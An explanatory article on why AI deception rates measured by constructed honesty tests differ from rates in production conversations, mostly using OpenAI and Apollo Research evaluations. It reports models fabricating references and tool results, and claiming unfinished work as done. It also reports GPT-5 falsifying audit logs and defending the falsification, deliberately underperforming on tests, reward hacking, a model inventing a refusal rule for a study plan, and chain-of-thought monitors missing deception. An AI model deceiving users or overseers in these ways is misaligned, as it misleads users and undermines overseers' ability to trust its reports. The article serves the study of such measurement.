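# Why AI models' deception rates differ between honesty tests and real conversations

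## What counts as deception, and two ways to count it

AI language models sometimes misreport their own work. A chatbot may say that it searched the web when it didn't, or that it tested a program when it never ran the tests. Developers measure how often this happens in two ways. They give a model tasks that are likely to elicit such answers, and they look for such answers in samples of ordinary conversation. The two methods can give very different results for the same model. The *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety document OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025, reports that GPT-5 Thinking gave deceptive answers 9 to 17% of the time on three purpose-built tests, and about 2.1% of the time in conversations meant to represent real use.

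Most of the public evidence on this gap also comes from OpenAI, which labelled its own models' behavior with its own tools and its own definition of deception. That definition affects the measured rates more than one might expect.

### Deceptive answers and wrong answers

OpenAI counts an answer as deceptive when it "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took". The internal reasoning is the chain of thought, the text that models like GPT-5 Thinking write before they reply, where they try approaches, note doubts and plan what to tell the user. Users normally see at most a summary of it. The actions are steps such as running a search or executing code.

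Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. The model's chain of thought and its answer both give 1932, but the bridge opened in 1934. This is a good-faith error and doesn't count as deception. Now suppose the user asks for a museum's opening hours, and the model, without running any search, replies that it has checked the museum's website and the doors open at nine. That answer is deceptive even if the doors do open at nine.

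An answer can therefore be false but honest, or true but deceptive. OpenAI's September 2024 system card for o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model, describes a user who wanted a single word to fit six hints (OpenAI, 2024). In its chain of thought, the model arrived at "Magic", noted that it could not be sure, and went on to consider "Battle" and "Hope". It then told the user that "Magic" was the word that fit all the hints and listed reasons. "Magic" may have been right, but the answer was clearly deceptive because the model hid its doubt.

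OpenAI measures factual errors separately from deception. For GPT-5, it used a model with web access to check the claims in an answer against outside sources, and it reported the share of claims that were wrong. A check for deception instead compares the answer with the model's own reasoning and actions. A developer could therefore halve the number of factual errors without changing the number of deceptive answers.

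Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, later split deception into narrower types. These are the clearest ones in Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, with the part of the definition that each seems to fall under:

| Type | What the model does | What the answer misrepresents |
|---|---|---|
| Lying About Tools | Misstates what a tool returned, or invents a result | Actions |
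| Misrepresenting Work Completion | Claims to have finished a task that it did not finish | Actions |
| Claims Background Work | Tells the user that it is still working when it is not | Actions |
| Calculator Hacking | Uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search | Actions |
| Fabricated Facts | Presents as true what its chain of thought indicates is not | Reasoning |
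| Conceals Uncertainty | Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | Reasoning |

The boundary is less clear in practice. In OpenAI's best-known example, a user asked o1-preview for more references after a long exchange about brownie recipes. The chain of thought included a reminder that the model could not retrieve real web addresses and so "should format plausible ones". The model then gave the user twelve references with links and summaries, without warning that the links might not be real.

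A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion *Why is o1 so deceptive* objected that this might be a sincere mistake. Language models can recall many web addresses without looking them up, the baking site in the first link exists and has many brownie recipes, and GPT-4o treated the link as real when the commenter tried it. The objection is fair for that one link but weaker as a defence of the whole answer, because a model that plans to produce plausible-looking links and then offers them as references has misrepresented its reasoning, even if one of them works.

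The definition of deception can also change the count substantially. For the o1 models, OpenAI used a broader definition that covered knowingly giving false information and omitting crucial information in a way that could leave the user with a false belief. Of the 811 o1-preview answers flagged as deceptive, OpenAI classed 183 as unintentional errors and 221 as mostly harmless oddities, such as an answer cut off for length. The remaining 407, about half, would clearly fit the later definition.

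The full o1 model produced a different kind of doubtful case. OpenAI (2024), in the December update of the card, describes a user who asked for help with a study plan for a Chinese university. In its reasoning, the model invented a rule against helping because the request resembled academic cheating, and it replied only that it could not help. OpenAI did not consider this deception as such, but such invented rules made up 91 of the 180 flagged answers. Comparing deception rates from different years therefore requires checking how each study defined deception.

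### How a grader reads an answer

Hundreds of thousands of answers are too many to read by hand, so developers use a grader, which is a second language model with written instructions on what to look for. The grader receives the conversation, the chain of thought and the final answer, and returns a label. GPT-4o graded o1-preview's answers and also gave a reason for each label, which let OpenAI sort the flagged answers into groups. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking and had each grader judge only the last answer in a conversation, for one type of misbehaviour at a time. The deception rate is the number of flagged answers divided by the number of answers graded. It includes some honest answers that the grader flagged by mistake and leaves out some deceptive ones that the grader missed.

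A grader usually needs to read the model's chain of thought to recognise fabricated facts, because a fabricated reference and a misremembered one may look identical in the answer. Only the reasoning shows whether the model had already noted that it was making the reference up. A grader looking for hateful content can work from the answer alone.

As a result, the method works badly for models that write no chain of thought or an illegible one. OpenAI acknowledges that these models may also deceive users and that their deception is much harder to study. The lack of a published deception rate for such a model is therefore not evidence that it is honest.

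The other is that a chain of thought can leave things out. *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes experiments at Anthropic in which researchers gave models hints about the answer. The models often used the hints without mentioning them in their reasoning. If a model can omit a hint, it can presumably also omit that it is inventing a reference, and a grader would then mistake the invention for an honest error. Williams and colleagues think that reasoning is generally transparent enough for now, but they warn that this may not last. I would treat both kinds of published rate as counting only deception that leaves detectable evidence.

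### A rate given an occasion, and a rate overall

A constructed honesty test is a set of prompts or tasks written or selected because they are likely to draw deceptive answers. For one of its GPT-5 tests, OpenAI took questions about images and removed the images. The test rate is the share of answers on such a test that a grader labels deceptive. A production sample is a set of real user conversations chosen to represent ordinary use, not selected for difficulty. The production rate is the share of deceptive answers in that sample. Developers report it as a percentage or per 100,000 answers (2.1% is 2,100 per 100,000).

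The two differ mainly in how the prompts are selected, and where the prompts come from matters less. OpenAI also keeps a test set called Challenging Prompts, for disallowed content such as hate or help with violence. The prompts come from real users, but OpenAI chose them because earlier models had handled them badly. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card, OpenAI cautions that error rates on these prompts "are not representative of average production traffic". The caution is about disallowed content, but the same reasoning applies to any test, including an honesty test, whose prompts were picked for difficulty.

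Production counts trace back to 2024, when OpenAI ran a grader over o1-preview's answers to about 100,000 prompts and it flagged 0.8% of them. The prompts were synthetic, so that figure is only a forerunner of a production rate. AEI describes the GPT-5 system card, published a year later, as the first in which any leading developer explicitly reported monitoring chains of thought in real-world use.

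In the language of probability, the test rate is conditional and the production rate is overall. Call a situation that tempts the model to deceive an occasion: a search tool that returns errors, say, or a missing file, or a task too large to finish. Write O for an occasion and D for a deceptive answer. A constructed honesty test estimates P(D | O), the probability of deception given an occasion. A production sample estimates P(D), which depends on how common occasions are:

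P(D) = P(D | O) × P(O) + P(D | not O) × P(not O)

In an invented example, 60 of a model's 1,000 answers involve an occasion. The model deceives in 15% of those 60 and in 0.5% of the other 940. That makes 9 deceptive answers from the occasions and about 5 from the rest, for an overall rate of about 1.4%. A test made up of similar occasions would give a rate of 15% for the same model, and both rates would be correct.

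No fixed factor converts the test rate into the production rate. If the search tool develops a fault, so that 200 of the 1,000 answers involve an occasion, the production rate rises to 3.4% while the test rate stays at 15%, although the model hasn't changed. If the developer instead retrains the model to deceive half as often when it meets an occasion, the test rate halves to 7.5%. With the original 60 occasions, the production rate falls by only about a third, because the retraining doesn't affect the deceptive answers that arise elsewhere.

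GPT-5 Thinking's two deception rates measure different things, so neither is a distorted version of the other. The test rate of 9 to 17% measures how often the model deceives in situations such as when its tools fail, while the production rate of 2.1% measures how often users meet deception. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) takes much the same view of misbehaviour in general. It recommends targeted tests for rare but severe failures and representative conversations for the problems that users are likely to encounter, and it calls its method for the latter "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial testing. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not show up in even a carefully drawn sample of one million.

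Both rates depend on more than the model. The test rate also depends on the situation the tester sets up, and small changes to that situation can make a large difference. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports an example from a test called Log Falsification. GPT-5 deceived in 3.4% of runs when the instructions gave it a goal in mild terms, such as "Your goal is X", and in 21% when they added that nothing else mattered. A test rate is therefore of little use without a description of the test. The production rate also depends on what people use the model for, and Williams and colleagues list new applications, new third-party tools, world events and seasonal habits among the things that can change this.

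The production rate also measures the share of answers flagged, not the share of users affected. At 2.1%, a user who receives 100 answers should expect about two that a grader would flag. If flagged answers were distributed randomly, roughly 88% of such users would get at least one. They probably aren't, since a user whose search tool is broken may get several in an afternoon, and a user who only wants spelling help may never get any.

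## How constructed honesty tests produce their rates

Constructed honesty tests take a problem that happens occasionally in ordinary use, such as a search tool failing, and make it happen every time. The tester picks an obstacle that will keep the model from doing what the user asks, writes tasks around it and runs the model on them. A grader then labels each answer, and the test rate is the share labelled deceptive.

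In one of its honesty tests, OpenAI took CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and deleted the charts. A question might still ask which of two curves peaks first. The model can either tell the user that no chart arrived or pick a curve, which falsely implies that it saw the chart. The o3 model, the predecessor of GPT-5 Thinking, gave deceptive answers to 87% of these questions, compared with 9% for GPT-5 Thinking.

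An impossible task also makes grading easier. When a model claims to have fixed a bug that it could have fixed, the grader has to check whether it did. If the fix needed a network connection that the model didn't have, the claim is almost certainly false. But such a test covers only situations where the honest answer is some form of "I couldn't do this". It would not detect a model that finishes its work and then exaggerates how carefully it checked the result.

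The GPT-5 card has results for four tests:

| Test | Obstacle | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding Deception | An impediment that the model cannot remove, such as missing network access | 47% deceptive | 17% deceptive |
| Browsing Broken Tools | A browsing tool that does not work | 61% deceptive | 11% deceptive |
| CharXiv Missing Image | A question about a chart, without the chart | 87% deceptive | 9% deceptive |
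| AbstentionBench | A question with a false premise, missing details or no knowable answer | 0.44 recall | 0.53 recall |

AbstentionBench, which other researchers built, measures recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines to answer, so a higher score is better here. GPT-5 Thinking answered 47% of the questions it should have declined, and o3 answered 56%. These are not deception rates, because a model that misses a false premise may be answering in good faith.

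The coding rate is an average over 11 kinds of obstacle. If a share w₁ of the tasks uses the first obstacle and the model deceives on a share r₁ of those, and so on, then:

test rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₁r₁₁

A test's overall deception rate depends on the weights the tester gives the obstacles (the w's) as well as the model's deception rate on each one (the r's). Suppose a test had only two obstacles, and a model deceived on 40% of the tasks that were too large to finish and 5% of those that lacked network access. The overall rate would be 22.5% if the tasks were split evenly, but 33% if four-fifths of them were too large. GPT-5 Thinking deceived less than o3 on 10 of the 11 obstacles, so almost any mix would have shown an improvement, but the 17% figure depends on the mix OpenAI used.

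The measured rate also depends partly on luck. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks alongside these rates. If there were 200 coding tasks, a measured rate of 17% could reflect a true rate of about 12% to 23%. That uncertainty hardly matters for a drop from 47% to 17%, but it does matter for some of the smaller differences between later models.

### Training on the same obstacles

OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking on obstacles like these before testing it. It gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks that needed missing hardware or were too large to finish. In others, OpenAI disabled the model's tools or made them return error codes. In a third group, it removed something the request depended on. OpenAI's example is a question about an unavailable image.

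This training was meant to counter deception that models learn during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and a grader rewards the good ones. If the grader is fallible, a confident guess can get the same reward as real work, and the model learns to bluff. OpenAI's new environments reversed that incentive for the kinds of task they contained, but it may have remained for other kinds.

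The fall from 87% to 9% on missing images therefore has two possible explanations. GPT-5 Thinking may have learned to be open about failure in general, or only to point out missing images. Either would produce a rate of about 9% on a test made up of missing images.

The results of the four tests give some support to the narrower explanation. Compared with o3, GPT-5 Thinking had about 90% fewer failures on missing images, 82% fewer on broken browsing tools and 64% fewer on the coding tasks, but only 16% fewer on AbstentionBench, the test least connected to the training environments. This is weak evidence, because spotting a false premise takes knowledge that training in candour doesn't supply, and o3 had far more room for improvement on the missing images.

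A better check would use a kind of obstacle that the model had never met in training. In its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, OpenAI warns that its two tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in, say, an email) come from the same data as the training, so they can't show how well the model resists new attacks. It gives no such warning about its deception tests, and it doesn't say how far their tasks overlapped with the training tasks.

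The improvement is still real for the situations tested. Users forget attachments and tools break, and a model that admits this is more useful than one that invents an answer. But because of the overlap, the drop is weaker evidence about other situations where a model might deceive, such as writing a long report after skipping a source.

### How an output instruction changes the rate

OpenAI ran similar tests on the next two models. It also added a set of prompts resembling those that had drawn deceptive answers in ChatGPT before. The OpenAI results moved in different directions:

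| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resembling past deception in ChatGPT | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Browsing Broken Tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding Deception | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Missing charts, with strict rules for the form of the answer | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing charts, with lenient rules for the form of the answer | 34.1% | 54% |

GPT-5.2 looks twice as honest as GPT-5.1 in the first row but much less honest in the last two.

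Some of the missing-image questions had strict instructions about the form of the answer, such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows this instruction can't tell the user that the chart is missing. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 tended to follow it and give a number. With lenient instructions, GPT-5.2's deception rate was about 35 percentage points lower, while GPT-5.1's hardly changed. OpenAI doesn't say whether the strict and lenient versions contain the same questions. GPT-5.1's nearly identical rates suggest that, apart from the instruction, the questions in both versions are about equally likely to draw a deceptive answer, so the instruction probably accounts for most of GPT-5.2's difference.

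Whether an integer on its own is deceptive can be argued either way. The user ruled out any explanation, and a person filling in a form with a box for a number might also just enter one. But giving a number implies that the model read a chart, and its reasoning may show that it knew there was none. If an automated system passed the number to another program, nobody would have a chance to notice. It seems right to count these answers as deceptive, but the 88.8% rate for GPT-5.2 measures both how willing it is to make things up and how it weighs obeying instructions against being candid.

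OpenAI says the strict prompts only partly explain the problem. Even when the requirements were lenient, GPT-5.2 answered 54% of the questions, compared with 34% for GPT-5.1.

GPT-5's 9% also may not be comparable with the later rates in this series. OpenAI described GPT-5's rate as the share of answers classified as deceptive, but it described the GPT-5.2 test as measuring whether the model attempts an answer at all. An answer such as "I can't see the chart, but such curves usually peak early" might pass under the first description and fail under the second. If the grading changed in this way, that could explain some of the rise from 9% to 34%.

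The rise in the coding result from 17.6 to 25.6% may also include answers that are odd rather than deceptive. In some tasks the request didn't match the code the model was working in, as if a user had asked for a change to a payment page in a program without one. GPT-5.2 tended to try to build the whole missing program from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign, because the model made a good-faith attempt and did not simply claim success. That seems fair if the model told the user what it had done, but OpenAI doesn't report how often it did. With 200 tasks per model, a rise of 8 percentage points would also be of borderline statistical significance.

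### Covert actions in Apollo Research's tests

OpenAI's tests give the model a task it can't do. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested GPT-5 before its release, also studies what a model does when honesty has a downside. It counts covert actions, such as submitting falsified measurements, breaking a promise not to use a forbidden tool, and deliberately doing badly on a test to avoid losing capabilities.

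In the Log Falsification test, the model has one tool for taking a measurement and another for reporting it to an auditor. Everything works, so the model could report what it measured. But an honest report may lead regulators to shut down the organisation the model works for. The true measurement is on record, so a false report is easy to identify.

A forceful statement of the goal raised GPT-5's rate of false reports from about 3% to 21%. When the audit continued, GPT-5 usually stood by its false report, doing so in 18% of all runs with the forceful wording. In these runs, it typically reasoned that the stated goal overrode its usual policy of honesty. With the milder wording, its justifications were stranger. When asked to report a refrigerator's temperature, GPT-5 invented a backup refrigerator and made up a temperature for it.

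The older o3 model made false reports in no more than about 1% of runs on this test under either wording. Yet across all 24 of Apollo Research's environments, o3 took covert actions in 5.12% of cases on average, compared with 2.46% for GPT-5. Despite its lower average, GPT-5 was roughly 20 times as deceptive as o3 in one environment, so the average would have misled someone choosing a model to report safety readings.

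Apollo also tested a helpful-only version of GPT-5, which lacks the usual safety training. It averaged 28.36% across the environments and falsified the log in 93% of runs even with the milder wording. The difference from the released model suggests that training strongly affects these rates.

The measured rate also depends on how deception is defined. After OpenAI published the system card, Apollo Research adopted a stricter definition for one environment, the Impossible Coding Task, and the rate there fell from 57% to 2.1%, although the model's behaviour had not changed. If all 24 environments count equally, this revision alone lowered the overall average by about 2.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the 2.46% that remained.

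### Constructed tests in 2026

OpenAI did not report deception rates from constructed tests for every later model. The alignment section of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) has no coding-deception or broken-tool rates. OpenAI had the new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the last answer in past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often it would deceive users. OpenAI reported constructed tests again in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), which compares Sol with its successor, Astra.

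In one test, Broken Search Tool, the model receives a task that would normally require a web search, but search is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that it couldn't search. At the setting that allows the most reasoning, Sol failed 77.8% of the time and Astra 1.6%.

Sol's test differs too much from the earlier browsing test for the gap between Sol's 77.8% failure rate and GPT-5.2's 9.1% to show a collapse in honesty within a year. In the newer test, OpenAI counts silence as a failure, so a model that answers from memory and never mentions searching fails even though it may not have misrepresented anything it did. OpenAI also ran the test without the standard instructions it gives the model in its own products, including some meant to prevent deceptive behaviour, so ChatGPT users get a different configuration from the one tested.

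Separate evidence indicates that Sol had a real problem with unavailable tools. OpenAI examined how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour from Sol's chain of thought alone, in tests with flaky tools and impossible coding tasks. In the cases the monitor missed, Sol typically recognised that its tools weren't working. It then treated the failure as temporary, considered speculative workarounds or even planned to be open about the problem. Only the final answer, which the monitor couldn't see, presented unverified work as complete. GPT-5.5 more often stated in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes.

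A grader that reads only a model's reasoning may miss a false report in its final answer. For Sol, such a grader would have produced a lower deception rate than one that also read the answers.

The coding test in the Astra card covers false claims about completed actions, access to tools, verification and ongoing background work. OpenAI reports the result as a multiple, with Sol's rate four times Astra's. In a later, slightly updated version of the tests, Sol's rate was nearly eight times that of GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the new family. Such multiples are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A fourfold difference could mean 40% against 10%, or 0.4% against 0.1%, which would have quite different consequences for users. OpenAI says it chose tasks likely to elicit dishonesty and doesn't expect the rates to match those in production.

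Multiples also become unstable when one of the rates is small. OpenAI first reported that Sol failed the search test 10 times as often as Astra, but the later figures of 77.8% and 1.6% imply a factor of almost 50. If Sol's rate was about the same both times, a drop in Astra's rate from about 8% to 1.6% would be enough to produce that change. OpenAI revised the test, which may account for some or all of the change. In the later figures, Astra's rate also varied with its settings. With simulated time limits ranging from four minutes to one year, it failed between 2.5% and 3.3% of the time, up to about twice its rate at the maximum reasoning setting.

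Apollo Research also tested a near-final version of Astra, in six environments. In one, the model worked on a simulated study of AI welfare and could falsify data labels. OpenAI reports that Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. The sample sizes are very different, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Sol's true rate in this environment was probably between 27 and 46%, and Astra's between 0.1 and 0.3%.

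Apollo then ran 20,000 control runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of the systems under study. Astra falsified nothing. At its earlier rate, it would have falsified data about 34 times, so the change to the prompt almost certainly lowered the rate, even though it was already close to zero.

Apollo judged that these low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Apollo had only three days for the work, and Astra's reasoning often included statements that it was being tested.

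## Rates from real conversations, and the size of the gap

A production rate is calculated from ordinary conversations, with no invented obstacles. A few users will have hit a broken tool or forgotten an attachment. Most will not have, but the rate includes the answers they received too.

### From conversations to a rate

Williams and colleagues give the fullest account of the procedure. They chose user messages at random from ChatGPT traffic and cut each conversation off there, so the reply to that message became the last answer. Software removed account details and other identifying information. Graders then checked the last answer for one type of misbehaviour at a time, which gives a separate rate for each.

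For GPT-5, OpenAI used a monitor to flag deception of any kind, then a second classifier to sort the flagged answers into categories. This gives an overall rate directly, whereas rates from separate graders for each category can't simply be added up, because one answer may be counted in several.

GPT-5 Thinking had a lower deception rate than o3 in every category except one, in which the model decided not to cite sources although its instructions required it to. In many of those cases, it had nothing relevant to cite. OpenAI notes that the overall rate combines relatively minor deception with more worrying kinds.

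The measured deception rate can depend on whether researchers sample messages or conversations. Picking messages at random favours long conversations, because they contain more messages. Suppose half of all conversations have 2 answers each, and 0.5% of those answers are deceptive, while the other half have 20 answers each, and 2% of those are deceptive. A random sample of answers would give a deception rate of about 1.9%, but a random sample of conversations, with one answer from each, would give 1.25%. Williams and colleagues sampled messages, while OpenAI says it sampled conversations for its GPT-5.6 forecasts and regenerated the last answer in each.

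Removing personal details can also affect the count. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it may produce false positives for fabricated facts, and more of them for one model than for another. OpenAI doesn't explain how, but a user might, for example, paste in a letter and ask the model to fill in a form. If the software has deleted the address from the letter, the model might make one up. The grader would be right to flag that answer, but the model had no need to invent an address in the original conversation.

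### Who wrote the graded answers

OpenAI's production rates also differ in how the model came to answer the users' messages.

The most direct source is live traffic after release. Williams and colleagues graded about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026, starting a week after the model's release, and about 200,000 conversations each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. These samples come closest to what users actually encountered, but a developer can collect them only once the model is in use.

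The 2.1% for GPT-5 Thinking came earlier, when OpenAI used its monitor to check answers from a near-final version of the model. The answers came from a large set of conversations representative of real use, though OpenAI doesn't say how many. Sampling error is unlikely to matter much. If there were 100,000 answers, for example, a measured rate of 2.1% would be accurate to within about 0.1 percentage points. Any changes made to the model after this measurement could matter more.

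For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI used traffic from an A/B test it ran with real users before releasing GPT-5.2. An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions of a product, which normally ensures that each version serves similar users over the same period. If that was true here, differences in what people asked can't explain much of the difference in deception. This is probably the cleanest comparison of two models' deception rates in production that OpenAI has published.

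In a deployment simulation, no user ever sees the new model's answers.

### How deployment simulation works

A deployment simulation estimates how a new model, X, would have answered people who were talking to an older one, Y. Williams and colleagues divide it into five steps:

1. Take recent conversations with Y, choose user messages at random, and cut each conversation off after the chosen message.
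2. Have X write the next answer. Y's earlier answers stay in place.
3. Search X's answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that no existing category covers.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for every grader, and calculate the share of X's answers that each one flags.
5. If the developer releases X, run the same graders on live traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

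The notation r(X → Y) means the rate at which model X misbehaves in conversations taken from model Y. It serves as a forecast of r(X), the rate at which X misbehaves after release. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was r(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2), which used conversations from GPT-5.2 because OpenAI never released a GPT-5.3 Thinking.

The new model, X, therefore continues conversations that another model, Y, conducted. If Y claimed earlier to have read a web page, X has to continue from that claim, even if X would never have made it. The user also can't reply to X, so the simulation doesn't test whether X would stand by a false claim when challenged. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several further turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

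Tools are harder to simulate than conversation. A search engine that failed for Y may work for X, and then X has no failed search to lie about. In coding work, the model also edits files and contacts other systems. An unreleased model with access to the real files and systems could do the damage that the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. Because it could see the original conversation, it could also reproduce tool failures that happened the first time. This matters for measuring deception because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

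In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one instead of with the old one's live rate. Suppose the simulation multiplies every true rate by some unknown factor k. Then:

k × r(new) ÷ (k × r(old)) = r(new) ÷ r(old)

If a simulation misstates deception rates by the same factor for both models, the factor cancels when the rates are compared, so the simulation can still show correctly whether deception will rise or fall. OpenAI's warning about fabricated facts in the GPT-5.5 card suggests that the bias sometimes differs between models.

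### The published rates

OpenAI has reported overall deception rates in production for four models. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's answers and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's as deceptive, and it reports rates of 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

OpenAI doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 had a much higher rate than the models before and after it. Calculator hacking, in which a model misuses the browser as a calculator, first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues class it as reward hacking, which means gaming the measure developers use to reward a model. OpenAI included reward hacking in the 7.7%, so calculator hacking may account for part of the rise.

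For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report separate rates from live traffic. The table gives these alongside GPT-5.2's, per 100,000 answers:

| Type | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated Facts | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting Work Completion | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Conceals Uncertainty | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying About Tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Calculator Hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Claims Real-World Experiences | 49.0 | 34.5 |
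| Confirmation Hacking | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Claims Background Work | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Sum | 953.7 | 1,130.6 |

"Claims Real-World Experiences" covers a model claiming, for example, to have eaten at a restaurant. "Confirmation Hacking" means asking the user for needless confirmation instead of doing the task, which hardly fits OpenAI's definition of deception.

The sum rose by 19% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, mostly because the rate of lying about tools more than tripled. That increase is too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.2's rate of 65 per 100,000 corresponds to roughly 130 flagged answers in about 200,000 conversations, so its true rate was probably between 54 and 76 per 100,000. Concealed uncertainty and misrepresented work, two of the largest categories, barely changed.

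Starting with the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI used simulations to forecast deception rates before release. It charted the rates by category and stopped quoting one overall figure in the text. That card also added calculator hacking and needless requests for confirmation to the deceptive behaviours that OpenAI counts. OpenAI used the forecast mainly to trigger an investigation if one of the more serious categories got much worse.

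The April 2026 forecast for GPT-5.5 was higher than for GPT-5.4 in some categories and lower in others. Fabricated facts appeared to have increased, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details had created false positives in that category.

In July, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would conceal uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent completed work about 30% less often. It saw no calculator hacking. Its significance test allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category and did not correct for the number of categories. If OpenAI tracked the eight categories in the table, it should expect up to 0.8 false alarms even if nothing had changed, so one of the two improvements could be noise.

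OpenAI was not worried by the increases it saw, partly because it considered the overall rate of fabricated facts "very low". Yet fabricated facts were the largest category for GPT-5.4 in the study by Williams and colleagues, at 0.3%. The rate may have fallen since then, the measurement may have changed, or OpenAI may regard 0.3% as very low.

Comparisons between cards are difficult for the same reason. OpenAI changed its simulation so much between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts against GPT-5.5's live rates. The blogger thezvi complains in *GPT-5.6* that many of the card's measurements are incompatible with past ones, but welcomes the shift from challenging prompts to actual traffic.

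In September, OpenAI presented a simulation for GPT-6 Astra that used more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own employees. Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation doesn't extend this series because the flags cover misaligned behaviour of every kind, such as using privileged access without clear approval, and so don't give a deception rate.

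All of these rates come from OpenAI. Other developers may publish comparable rates, but none of the works cited so far includes any. So it is unclear whether these rates, or the gap between them and the test rates, are typical of the industry.

Outsiders could use public conversations to roughly estimate the rates for other developers' models. Williams and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's models with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that volunteers agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last answer in 100,000 of these conversations. Outsiders would usually have to grade such answers without seeing the chain of thought.

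### Conversations that the samples leave out

The live samples are large, but they don't cover all of ChatGPT's use. Williams and colleagues included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats (which don't appear in a user's history), conversations by OpenAI employees, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API (through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products). They also excluded conversations with file attachments, because their software couldn't process them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI likewise used data only from consenting users, and only conversations that were purely text.

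Some of these exclusions probably lower the measured rate. Codex users give the model long programming tasks, in which it has many chances to claim that it ran a test or fixed a bug. In its own staff's coding work, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although the model knew it hadn't been. The script had just assigned the expected answer. A ChatGPT sample without Codex would miss such a case.

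The sample excludes conversations with file attachments. If a user uploads a 200-page contract and the model reads ten pages but claims to have read all of it, that conversation is left out, and no test described so far covers this situation. A conversation in which the user forgets to attach a chart can still enter the sample because it has no attachment. This is the situation that OpenAI's missing-image test recreates.

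The effect of the other exclusions is harder to guess. People may use Temporary Chats for sensitive questions, but it isn't clear that models deceive more often when answering those. API traffic is varied, and OpenAI notes that many API requests don't use browsing tools. A model without a search tool can't misreport what a search returned, but it may be more likely to claim falsely that it looked something up.

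The excluded traffic could change the overall rate considerably. In an invented example, it makes up 30% of all use and 5% of its answers are deceptive. Taking GPT-5.4's sum of 1.13% as the rate for the rest:

0.7 × 1.13% + 0.3 × 5% ≈ 2.3%

That is twice the rate in the sample. Williams and colleagues accordingly say that their estimates best represent the filtered traffic.

The rates also leave out OpenAI's faster models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, a fast model answered most questions and a router sent the harder ones to GPT-5 Thinking. The 2.1% applies only to GPT-5 Thinking. Harder questions may give a model more opportunities to deceive, in which case the rate across all ChatGPT answers would be lower than 2.1%. But the fast model may bluff more often, and a grader can't check this in the same way because that model has no chain of thought.

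### Two production rates for GPT-5.2

Two production rates for the same model can also differ. OpenAI says in its system card that GPT-5.2 was deceptive 1.6% of the time, but the rates that Williams and colleagues later published for the model add up to 0.95%.

Even 0.95% is a maximum, because the sum counts an answer twice if two graders flagged it. If no answer received more than one label, the share of answers with at least one would equal the sum. If the smaller categories fell entirely within the largest, it would equal the rate for fabricated facts. So:

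0.27% ≤ share of answers flagged at least once ≤ 0.95%

The figure in the card is therefore between 1.7 and 6 times as high.

OpenAI may have counted more kinds of behaviour for the card than Williams and colleagues did. The card lists invented tool results, fabricated facts and citations, overconfidence, reward hacking and false claims of background work, "among others". In the GPT-5 study, OpenAI also counted failures to cite sources, which Williams and colleagues don't track. But their list includes needless requests for confirmation, which the card doesn't name. Without those, their sum falls to 0.91% and the gap widens slightly.

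The graders may also have applied different standards. Williams and colleagues had each grader look for one narrowly defined behaviour, using slightly refined versions of earlier definitions. If OpenAI used a broader monitor for the card, as it did for GPT-5, that monitor could have flagged answers that fit none of the narrow definitions. It might also have mistakenly flagged honest answers more often.

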